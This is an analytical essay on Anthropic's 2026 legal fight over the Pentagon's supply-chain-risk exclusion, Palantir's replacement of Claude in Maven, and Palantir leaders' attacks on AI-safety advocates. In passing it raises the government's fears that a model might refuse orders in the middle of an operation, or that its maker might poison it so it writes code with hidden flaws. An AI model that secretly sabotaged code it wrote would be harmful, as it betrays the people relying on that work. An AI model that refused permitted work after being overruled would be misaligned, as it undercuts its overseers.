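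Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that malice was irrelevant. What counts, Katsas wrote, is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, describes their reading of the statute. Anthropic argued that the definition was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, and that every verb in it implied ill intent. The majority gave "manipulate" the dictionary meaning "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and took "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", neither of which requires a bad motive. On this reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is controlling how the product works, and when the model refuses a user's request, the company has denied the user that function.

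The majority then asked whether the Pentagon had enough evidence of such a risk, and deferred heavily to its judgement on national security. It found "ample support" in three facts. First, Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. For example, it has disabled help with making biological or nuclear weapons, and it trains the model on a "constitution" of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Second, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Third, a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation" had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

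The third fact appears to be the conversation between Anthropic and Palantir after the Maduro raid, although the D.C. Circuit does not name Palantir or the raid in its list of reasons. If so, the description overstates the evidence, since Michael himself had accepted that Anthropic's terms allowed the use. Lin, who had evidence about the same episode, pointed out that the record did not show whether the Anthropic executive was asking about Claude's abilities, about ethics or about something else, and that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use.

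The majority, however, needed only a reason for the Pentagon to be uncertain, not proof that Anthropic had objected. An alarmed call from a major contractor could provide that reason. Palantir's report of a single conversation, perhaps a misunderstanding, therefore seems to have become part of the legal basis for excluding its supplier.

Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to respond. On free speech, the majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the argument, which is mostly about timing. The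 Pentagon had given Anthropic the July 2025 agreement even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only after he had refused the contract term. Katsas wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's "seldom provides a sound basis for judging the lawfulness of federal executive action", and that the post, insults aside, was about the refusal.

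Timing cannot really settle this, because Amodei refused the term and publicised his refusal on the same day. Michael's memo is better evidence and supports Lin, because Michael treated Anthropic's dealings with the press as a separate concern from the contract. But he also wrote at length about the contract terms, and a judge who believes those alone would have been enough could still side with the Pentagon.

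Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free speech claim. She concluded from the statute's wording and legislative history that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also objected that if controlling a product is manipulation, as the majority's definition implied, then a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product.

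The text gives some support to each side. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the listed verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice, and extracting secret data does harm whatever the motive. But the list begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general word at the end of a list as covering the same kind of thing as the earlier items. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

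I think Henderson's worry about consequences is the harder one to answer. For example, a company might sell the Pentagon translation software with a limit of ten thousand pages a day. The limit controls how the product operates and disallows a use, so under the majority's definitions the company is manipulating its own software. The secretary would still have to determine that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work. But if the courts also defer to him on those points, the company would depend mainly on his good judgment.

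### How both rulings can stand

The two courts' rulings on the statutes are compatible. Lin decided that Anthropic was not an "adversary" likely to "subvert" a system. The D.C. Circuit decided that it was a "person" who might "manipulate" a product, a finding that did not require hostility.

The two rulings do contradict each other on the Constitution. Lin found retaliation and a denial of due process in nearly the same events that Katsas found lawful. That disagreement can persist because neither court has authority over the other. Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. In August, the government's appeal against her preliminary injunction was on hold there until the Washington court ruled. The 2018 law prevents Lin from reviewing an exclusion made under it.

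Anthropic's victory in California changes little for the Pentagon's own purchases, because the broader exclusion remains. It matters more elsewhere, because Lin also ruled against the civilian agencies that had dropped Claude on Trump's orders and against Hegseth's attempt to control what contractors do in their private business. The Washington ruling restores neither measure, because the 2018 law, as the Pentagon used it, covers only work for the Pentagon.

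### Three uses of Claude at Palantir

Palantir cannot supply Claude inside the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon buys Maven from Palantir, so a model that reads intelligence reports inside it is doing work for the Pentagon. The 2018 law allows the department to bar subcontracts that use an excluded supplier in this way. Obtaining Claude through Amazon would not help, because the majority upheld the exclusion as it applies to integrating Claude into the department's systems "by the Department or its contractors". The removal order also rules out Claude in Maven, since it covers all the Pentagon's systems and networks.

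Palantir is allowed to use Claude in commercial customers' applications. When an insurer pays Palantir for software that uses Claude to assess risks, the exclusion does not apply because no Pentagon contract is involved. Only the ban in Hegseth's post would have forbidden this, and the government has conceded that the ban had no basis in statute. Some commercial risk remains because, as Lin noted, the Pentagon has wide discretion over which contractors it hires and could quietly enforce the ban by not renewing the contracts of companies that ignored it.

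The commercial customer may also be a defence contractor. For example, an aircraft manufacturer might use a Palantir application with Claude to plan the production of both airliners and fighter jets. Only the fighters are Pentagon work, and using Claude to plan them could breach the manufacturer's own contract, even though Palantir sold the application as a commercial product.

It is unclear whether the exclusion forbids Palantir's engineers from using Claude to help write code for a Pentagon product. Suppose an engineer at Palantir's offices asks Claude for a routine that sorts sensor readings by time, then checks and corrects the code and includes it in the next version of Gotham. Claude never runs on a Pentagon system, so the instruction to remove it from systems and networks does not apply. But the prohibition also extends to contracts, and the 2018 law covers subcontracts that use the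 supplier "to perform work for the agency", as the D.C. Circuit paraphrases it. A subscription to a coding assistant may or may not be such a subcontract. MeriTalk describes the label as blocking contractors from using Anthropic's models "on defense contracts". That description would cover the engineer's use of Claude, but the majority's concern with "integration" into the Pentagon's systems might not.

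A Pentagon regulation under section 3252 would probably help her. It exempts "any equipment acquired by a contractor incidental to a contract", and it covers a contractor's tools only if the contract requires their use expressly or to a significant extent. A Palantir contract for Gotham need not require Claude. But the regulation applies to section 3252, the law under which Anthropic won, and nothing obliges the Pentagon to read the same exception into the 2018 law.

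The reasons for the exclusion do not settle the matter either. The majority's main worry, that Claude might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, does not apply to finished code. The government's other worry, that Anthropic might poison a model, still applies in part, because a poisoned model could in theory write code with a hidden flaw. Palantir's engineers can look for such a flaw before they ship the product, so the case for a ban is weaker here than for Maven, though not absurd.

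Because Gotham is built on Foundry, shared code makes compliance harder still. An engineer could legitimately use Claude to improve Foundry for an airline and find the same code in a military product a few months later. Trade associations for government contractors raised this kind of problem in the California case, saying their members had "no clear guidance" on products containing work that Anthropic's models had assisted. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping would be safest, but expensive for a company with as much private business as Palantir. A cheaper precaution would be to keep Claude away from teams and shared code that serve the Pentagon until the department says what it wants.

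### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or "en banc", meaning before the full court. It argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Supreme Court precedent, earlier D.C. Circuit cases and Lin's ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's broader warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

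The full court may well take the case. Morse (2026) forecast on 20 November that it probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published by the legal publication Lawfare. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, particularly as full-court rehearings are rare and judges tend to be cautious about military procurement. But the split decision and the direct conflict with Lin on the Constitution make this case a stronger candidate than most.

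If the full court agreed to rehear the case, it could adopt Henderson's reading of the statute, which would end the exclusion without ruling on free speech, or it could uphold the exclusion on narrower grounds. By early December, the court had not announced a decision on the petition. The exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force, and Palantir still could not supply the Pentagon with Claude.

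## Replacing Claude in Palantir's military software, March to October 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Palantir therefore had to remove Claude from Maven while the military was using both in a war.

On 4 March, Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cited two people familiar with the matter who said Maven used prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated steps) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Reuters could not find out how long this would take, and Palantir, Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon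 and other national security agencies were potentially worth more than $1 billion.

Maven seems to have depended on Claude in two ways. It called the model while running, and developers had used Claude Code to write some of the material around it. Code that Claude wrote still works after Claude is removed, but instructions written for Claude may not work well with the model that replaces it.

### What Claude did inside Maven

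Maven descends from Project Maven, which Google designed in the 2010s to help analysts get through enormous amounts of video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected to working for the Pentagon, and Palantir took over. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes today's Maven as a collection of components. Some handle a particular job, such as command and control, and others are specialised AI models, for example for spotting objects in satellite images. Together they generate targets, match weapons to them and assess the damage afterwards. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign.)

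Defense One concluded that Claude was an optional add-on to Maven. The components that assess damage and combine data are older than any large language model, and AIP offered other AI models before Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks. Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, added that Claude helped the other components work together, rather like a sophisticated control panel for the human operator, and did not recommend targets directly.

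Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, similarly said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain places. She said it worked more like a chatbot than an agent acting by itself and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

These accounts are consistent with Albergotti's figure of 10% to 20% for the model's share of Palantir's software. They are good evidence that Maven could run without Claude, but weaker evidence that its users would not miss Claude.

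### Claude in the Iran campaign

Two people familiar with the military's use of AI confirmed that it had used Claude for the attack on Iran and was still using it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. The Washington Post reported that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, helped them find and prioritise targets in real time, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Post also reported that, over the previous year, most parts of the military had come to use Maven with Claude daily.

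It is less clear which of this work Claude did. The Decoder, also summarising the Post, reported that the system, Maven, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, but several of Maven's components could have produced a coordinate or a ranking. Michael mentioned more routine work to CBS News, such as synthesising documents and making logistics more efficient. Senior officials quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose the weapons, but did not specify Claude's role. Claude was part of a system that helped select targets in Iran, but none of these reports establishes that Claude itself proposed any of them.

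The military kept using Claude after Trump and Hegseth told it to stop. Two of the Post's sources said it would continue until a replacement was ready. On 12 March, two weeks into the war, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC, "Our products are integrated with Anthropic." He said they would probably be integrated with other language models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). AIP already worked with other companies' models, so Karp may have been thinking of classified work, where Claude had no real equivalent.

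### How to replace a model

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", and the magazine said it would take minutes. The switch itself is simple. A platform like AIP sits between the application and the model, so an engineer can redirect the application's requests to another model by changing a setting. The difficulty is that the new model will respond differently to the same requests.

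For example, the naval analyst's application for finding cargo ships that behave oddly sends Claude the same prompt with every question. Its engineers wrote the prompt and adjusted the wording by trial and error until the results were good. Perhaps Claude kept listing doubtful cases, so they added the sentence "Include a ship only if the evidence is clear." A more cautious model might list no ships when given the same sentence.

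Tool calls, the model's requests for searches, can fail too. Each must give the name of the search, the area and the dates in a fixed format. The prompt and its examples might have led Claude to give the area as coordinates. If Claude's successor writes "the northern end of the strait" instead, the search fails. If it gives the dates in the American order when the database uses the European one, the search may run but return results for the wrong month.

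Other software also has to read the model's answer. The mapping program needs each ship's position as two numbers in a set order. If the new model adds an introductory sentence, the program cannot read the answer and the map stays blank, which the analyst will notice at once. Reversed numbers are harder to notice because the map still shows the ship, but in the wrong place. The analyst may not discover the error until she has sent someone to look for the ship.

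Engineers look for these faults with a test set, a collection of past tasks with answers that people have checked. They give both models the same tasks and compare the results. In an invented example, the test set has 200 questions about ships, and Claude gets 184 of them right. The new model, using Claude's prompts, gets only 150. Of its 50 failures, 28 are answers in the wrong format, 12 are faulty tool calls and 10 are misreadings of the reports. The engineers rewrite the prompts, add a program that corrects the format, and run the test again. The new model now gets 185 right, one more than Claude. Comparing the two models question by question gives a less comfortable picture:

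| Invented results for 200 questions | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude right** | 175 | 9 |
| **Claude wrong** | 10 | 6 |

The new model correctly answers ten questions that Claude got wrong, but it misses nine that Claude got right. If those nine all involve port reports in Arabic, the new model is worse than Claude for an analyst who works mainly with such reports, even though its overall score is higher.

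This is close to what worried Kahn, who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much. Operators who have used Claude for months know which of its answers need checking. After the switch, they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Kahn thought the danger would be greatest early on. A question-by-question comparison helps because the engineers can warn users about the nine failures before anyone relies on the new model.

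The engineers should hold back some test questions while they rewrite the prompts, or they may end up with prompts that work only on the test. They should also ask each question several times, since a model's answers vary. A contractor quoted in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times said that Grok, one of the candidates, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

### Security approval

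A model that passes every test must still be installed on approved computers inside the classified network. That network is closed to the internet, so the military can't start using a new model online the day it comes out, as a private company usually can. A defence official told Defense One in February that Claude had reached the classified network first partly because it was the easiest to run on AWS, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's cloud computing. Google ran its models on its own cloud, xAI worked with Oracle, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026).

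Security reviewers then have to approve the replacement. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Defense One's sources said operators would also have to reconfigure the data they feed into the models, check that the replacements performed as expected, and work out again how to share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely.

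By Saunders's estimate, the work would have run into 2027, but that estimate may not have applied to Maven. He was talking about replacing a whole system, and Palantir was changing one component of a system the Pentagon had already approved. The Pentagon could also speed up its own reviews, and by March it had a strong reason to do so.

### Reluctant users and a missed deadline

Predictions about the transition varied widely. Before the ban, Defense One's sources expected it to take at least three months and possibly a year or more. Michael predicted little disruption, according to MeriTalk. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing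 Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that month that the government was beginning to use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, which was already reducing one obstacle.

Many of the people who had to give up Claude did not want to. The Reuters report in Air Force Times quotes a contractor who said the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the move because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". A technologist at the Pentagon said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift large amounts of data. One official said staff had in some cases gone back to using Microsoft Excel to do by hand what Claude had done for them. He said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". But another senior official said developers should not rely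 on a single tool.

These complaints are about the Pentagon as a whole, and none of the people quoted describes working in Maven after the switch. Some annoyance was also to be expected, since their employer was forcing them to give up a tool they liked. But the return to Excel is a specific, measurable loss, and it happened within weeks of the order.

Within five months of GenAI.mil's launch, the Pentagon had arranged to put other companies' AI on networks that handle information up to the secret level, DW reported. On 8 June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

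The March removal order set a deadline of 1 September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, a month after the deadline. He said the Palantir part, including Maven, had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

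If "months ago" means at least two, Maven was running without Claude by about July. Stanley said in March that the transition would not start for more than a month, so the work in Maven probably took three months or less once it began in earnest. That is at the fast end of what Defense One's sources expected. It also suggests that the source close to Palantir was right to play down the technical difficulty, at least compared with those who expected recertification to take a year or more.

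### "It's already been replaced"

Sankar made his own claim a month later, on 11 October, on the Sunday interview programme *Face the Nation*. The programme broadcast part of a longer conversation, which CBS News published in full as *Transcript* (2026). Of Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon, he said, "It's already been replaced," and he added that the change had had no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports him as saying that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as "open-weight" models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the users who built AI applications chose among them.

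The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so customers can run it on their own computers and retrain it. This partly addresses Michael's fear that a model might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, since the Pentagon could train the refusals out. The commercial models on the list do not offer the same freedom. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms but added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon had therefore replaced Claude partly with a model whose maker had sought a limit similar to one of Anthropic's two prohibitions.

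Sankar's claim that Palantir had replaced Claude in its own software is credible, because Michael had said the same a month earlier and both men were in a position to know. Sankar's statement about the Pentagon as a whole is harder to check. In September, a tenth of the classified work still ran on Claude, and Michael promised to finish replacing it by the end of that month. Sankar's remark fits that forecast, but Palantir does not run all of the Pentagon's classified systems.

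Whether Sankar's claim of "no operational impact" is true depends on what counts as an impact. If he meant that no mission had stopped for lack of a model, he was probably right, mainly because the military kept using Claude in the Iran campaign until it had a replacement. The outcome might have been very different if Palantir had obeyed Hegseth's post of 27 February and cut off Anthropic at once. If Sankar meant that nobody's work had suffered, the reports from March contradict him, at least outside Maven.

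Michael went further than Sankar and said the transition had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok far faster than both. This may well be true, since by September OpenAI had had half a year to improve its models, while the Pentagon's users would have been comparing them with the Claude they had used in the spring. But Michael was defending his own decision, and he gave no figures. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) similarly notes that Sankar was speaking as a contractor to the US military. No Maven user, named or anonymous, has publicly described the switch independently of these two men.

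The closest thing to an independent view comes from an official who uses GenAI.mil. He told Vincent that he pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. However, he blamed the government's set-up more than its models. GenAI.mil did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his email, and restoring Claude would fix neither problem. His experience is also weak evidence about Maven, which is a different platform with different tools.

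Michael also conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whatever one thinks of Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind its competitors, he said, the troops would have been left with inferior AI. This is the best argument that the replacement improved Maven, because an application that has changed models once has a test set and rewritten prompts that its engineers can reuse for the next change.

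### Planning a thousand strikes

On the same programme, Sankar said that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, or four hours per strike, and the new one takes about 14 seconds per strike.

That is too little time for a person to examine a target, so the four hours presumably cover assembling a plan from targets that others have already approved. Sankar presented targeting as a process and denied that AI picks the targets. Defense One, following Joshi, describes that process as starting when a commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places the military must not strike, such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises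 the commander on the consequences of the various strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to the units. It is unclear from Sankar's figures, as Stan reports them, which of these steps the four hours include. The figures also don't separate what language models contribute from what Maven's older components do, so they cannot show how much the military would lose by replacing Claude.

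Margaret Brennan, the host, asked him about the school in Minab, in southern Iran, that a US missile hit in the first hours of the war. The strike killed at least 175 people, many of them children, according to Iranian state media cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on a US target list and that the military may have mistaken it for a military site. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian base and was fenced off from it at some point between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data, apparently missed the change.

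None of these accounts attributes the strike to Claude or any other model. The evidence so far suggests that the error was in a database and may have been there for a decade. Defense One still held Maven partly responsible, arguing that the system let targeting move faster than people could check the data. It also said Central Command had failed to verify the entry against another agency's maps and imagery.

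The argument is plausible but incomplete. An out-of-date entry is wrong however fast the planning is, and a slower process helps only if somebody uses the extra time to check. Fifty planners with two weeks might have looked up the school or might have trusted the list too, but they would have had four hours per target to check. If one person now produces the same plan in an afternoon, any checking has to happen earlier, when intelligence staff build the database, and the military would need to move some of the people freed from planning to that job.

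### What the dispute did to Palantir's business

On 9 March, five days after Reuters reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed a letter making Maven a "program of record". This status gives a system longer-term Pentagon funding and makes it easier for the whole military to adopt. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) noted that Maven's continued use of Claude complicated the decision. Under the letter, Maven would also move to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office by 8 April. Stanley, who was in charge of finding substitutes for Claude, would then take over the most important system that used it.

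The Pentagon was expelling Anthropic in the same month that it made a longer commitment to Palantir, which suggests that it saw the model as replaceable and Maven as worth keeping. Maven continued to spread after the switch. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said that by September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military had used to analyse data.

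The dispute's financial cost to Palantir is harder to determine. Reuters did not report what the rebuilding would cost or whether Palantir or the Pentagon would pay for it. The figure of more than $1 billion is the potential value of all Palantir's Maven-related contracts, not a loss or the price of the repairs. One of those contracts, signed with an Army research laboratory in September 2024, before Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic, could be worth nearly $100 million over five years.

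Palantir's revenue from the US government would be a poor measure of that cost. Engineers who spend three months rewriting prompts add to a company's expenses but do not change its sales. Any growth in Maven's use would also raise revenue, which could mask the cost of the replacement. Nor could revenue show what Palantir would have earned if Claude had stayed in Maven.

Sankar has since used the episode as a selling point. He told CBS that the ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Customers who had watched the Pentagon lose its main AI supplier in an afternoon had reason to want that ability, and Palantir could now tell them that it had switched models in wartime.

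## What Palantir's leaders say about Anthropic and AI safety, 2025 to 2026

Palantir kept working with Anthropic after the Pentagon's ban, but its leaders were often rude about the AI labs in 2026. Karp complained about what the labs charge and whom they will serve. Sankar attacked what he sees as their beliefs, arguing that AI safety has become a secular religion and blaming effective altruism. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of hiding behind that movement's rhetoric.

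### Karp's complaint about the AI labs

On 1 July, Karp appeared on CNBC to discuss a deal with the chip maker Nvidia but spent some 20 minutes on the AI industry instead. He made a case against the AI labs in what Farrell (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview*, describes as a meltdown. Labs usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Karp said customers were "livid" about "paying for tokens that create no value" while handing over their data, and he called the prices a "wealth tax".

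Karp's complaint about pricing is reasonable, because an insurer whose application reads a 300-page claim file pays for every page, even if the summary is useless. But he gave no figures in the remarks Farrell quotes, and nobody could check his claim that "every single enterprise in this country" was upset. Palantir also adds to customers' bills, because applications built on AIP send their requests to the labs' models. His complaint about data does not apply to the Pentagon's use of Claude, which ran on classified networks that Anthropic could not see into.

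According to Farrell, Karp had asked earlier in the interview whether the United States would really "outsource the battlefield" to Silicon Valley's consensus, and called the idea "effing insane". Hegseth likewise objected to a supplier having a veto. Karp also accused the labs of calling their models too dangerous for the Department of War while supplying them to its adversaries. That is unfair to Anthropic, which had supplied the Pentagon for about a year and offered to continue with two prohibitions. In his February statement on the dispute, Amodei wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

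### Sankar's argument, October 2025 to October 2026

Sankar was making his argument before the dispute became public. On 30 October 2025, the New York Times published *What Palantir Sees*, his conversation with its columnist Douthat (2025). Sankar said that secular people in Silicon Valley were filling the "God-shaped hole in their heart" with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. He said religious people were the most sceptical of it. He also called predictions of doom a "fund-raising shtick", in which a lab tells investors that its technology will put everyone out of work, so they should own some of it.

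Sankar's evidence came from customers' workplaces. He cited an intensive-care nurse in Tampa who spends less time collating notes and more with her patients, and a manufacturer of submarine parts in New Hampshire that spends less time replanning work and more making parts. He said that workers like these were "wildly positive" about their children's future with AI, and that the people building the models would be less gloomy if they got out more.

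Sankar was just as relaxed about autonomous weapons. He pointed out that fighter jets in the 1970s already had radar that found targets the pilot could not see and missiles that steered themselves at the end of their flight. He considered newer systems different in degree rather than kind, and said a person would always supervise them. He also doubted that weapons would work well without human judgement, which is close to Amodei's reason for refusing to let Claude run them. The two men differ over whether a contract should say so. If Sankar is right that a person will always supervise these weapons, Anthropic's prohibition would have restricted the Pentagon very little.

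Sankar returned to the subject in September 2026, after a series of resignations at AI companies. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In his resignation note, quoted in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced their departures soon afterwards.

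Six days after Coxon resigned, the online publication The Free Press ran an essay by Sankar (2026), *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*. He called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its adherents to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Sankar also brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who promised to give away his fortune to protect humanity and is now serving 25 years for stealing billions from his customers.

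On CBS in October, Sankar called effective altruism a "millenarian doomsday cult" with a messianic complex and said most of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers shared its worldview, as Stan reported. His tone was milder with Ben Thompson later that month. The topics he had sent Thompson in advance included whether effective altruism had turned AI safety into a secular religion. "Clearly I think so," Sankar answered. According to Constantin, he said he did not mind what anyone believed but objected to people presenting such beliefs to the public as technical critiques.

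### AI as a substitute for religion

Others besides Sankar see a resemblance to religion. Duncan, a software engineer, argues that the community around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to think clearly but produced salvation stories of its own. The philosopher Émile Torres contends in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up hold the same futuristic faith, and calls their quarrel a "clash of eschatologies". Sankar seems to accept part of this, since he told Thompson that predictions of utopia have the same fault as predictions of doom.

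Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a similar complaint. In his January 2026 essay, he warned against thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way" and criticised people who had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He agrees with Sankar that some talk about AI is too religious, but not that this is a reason to dismiss the risk.

Why someone holds a belief does not settle whether it is true. Suppose a man joins a flood-watch group mainly for company and a sense of purpose, and one night he reports that the river has risen two metres. His neighbours might learn something about him by asking why he joined, but to find out whether he is right, they should check the river. The same applies to religious people who doubt that AGI is coming. Douthat, who is religious, volunteered that he might be too ready to dismiss the more extreme predictions.

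Sankar's oddest evidence is his claim on CBS that "so many AI researchers" had taken up smoking to show one another how sure they were that AI would cure cancer. Margaret Brennan told him this made no sense. He named no researchers and gave nothing to support the claim. Gruber (2026) dislikes Anthropic and openly hoped the story was true, but even *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking* notes the lack of names. The story also fits badly with the idea of a doomsday cult, because people who expect the world to end within the decade would have little reason to count on a cure for a disease that smoking usually takes much longer to cause.

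### Catastrophe and human agency

Sankar told Thompson that talk of utopia or extinction rejects human agency, and with it the duty to engineer AI systems carefully. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the outcome is already fixed, because such a person has no reason to build a safer system. But those he was answering acted as though people could still change what happens. Coxon put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10%. Chughtai wrote that humanity *might* be running out of time. Engels went to work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement asking the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026).

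His September essay appears to make the opposite accusation, that effective altruists want too much control over the future. The two accusations are consistent if he means that effective altruists deny agency to ordinary Americans while keeping it for themselves. But asking an elected government to regulate an industry is normal politics, and the government may refuse. The petitioners hardly controlled the White House, since President Trump was calling the warnings a "hoax" at about the time Sankar's essay appeared.

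Effective altruists also worry about the kind of takeover Sankar accuses them of planning. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an essay on the movement's forum, lists AI-assisted coups and the preservation of democracy among the problems its members should work on. That does not prove that their own proposals would be democratic. Sankar would have a stronger case if he focused on Anthropic's contract terms, because there a private company was limiting what an elected government could do with a product. He could also cite an estimate by Pirate Wires, which is hostile to the movement, that stock market listings by the AI companies could release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. Pirate Wires expects effective altruists to direct much of that money.

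### How many researchers share the worldview

Sankar gave no source for his claim about most of America's 2,000 AI researchers. The July statement does not establish it. Its 1,200 signatories equal 60% of 2,000, but they were employees of two companies, not necessarily researchers, and wanting to slow AI down does not make someone an effective altruist.

William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the movement is essentially about asking how one can do the most good with one's time or money. Someone can accept that idea and think AI is harmless, or be terrified of AI and have no interest in the movement's more unusual causes, such as shrimp welfare, which Sankar mocked in his essay.

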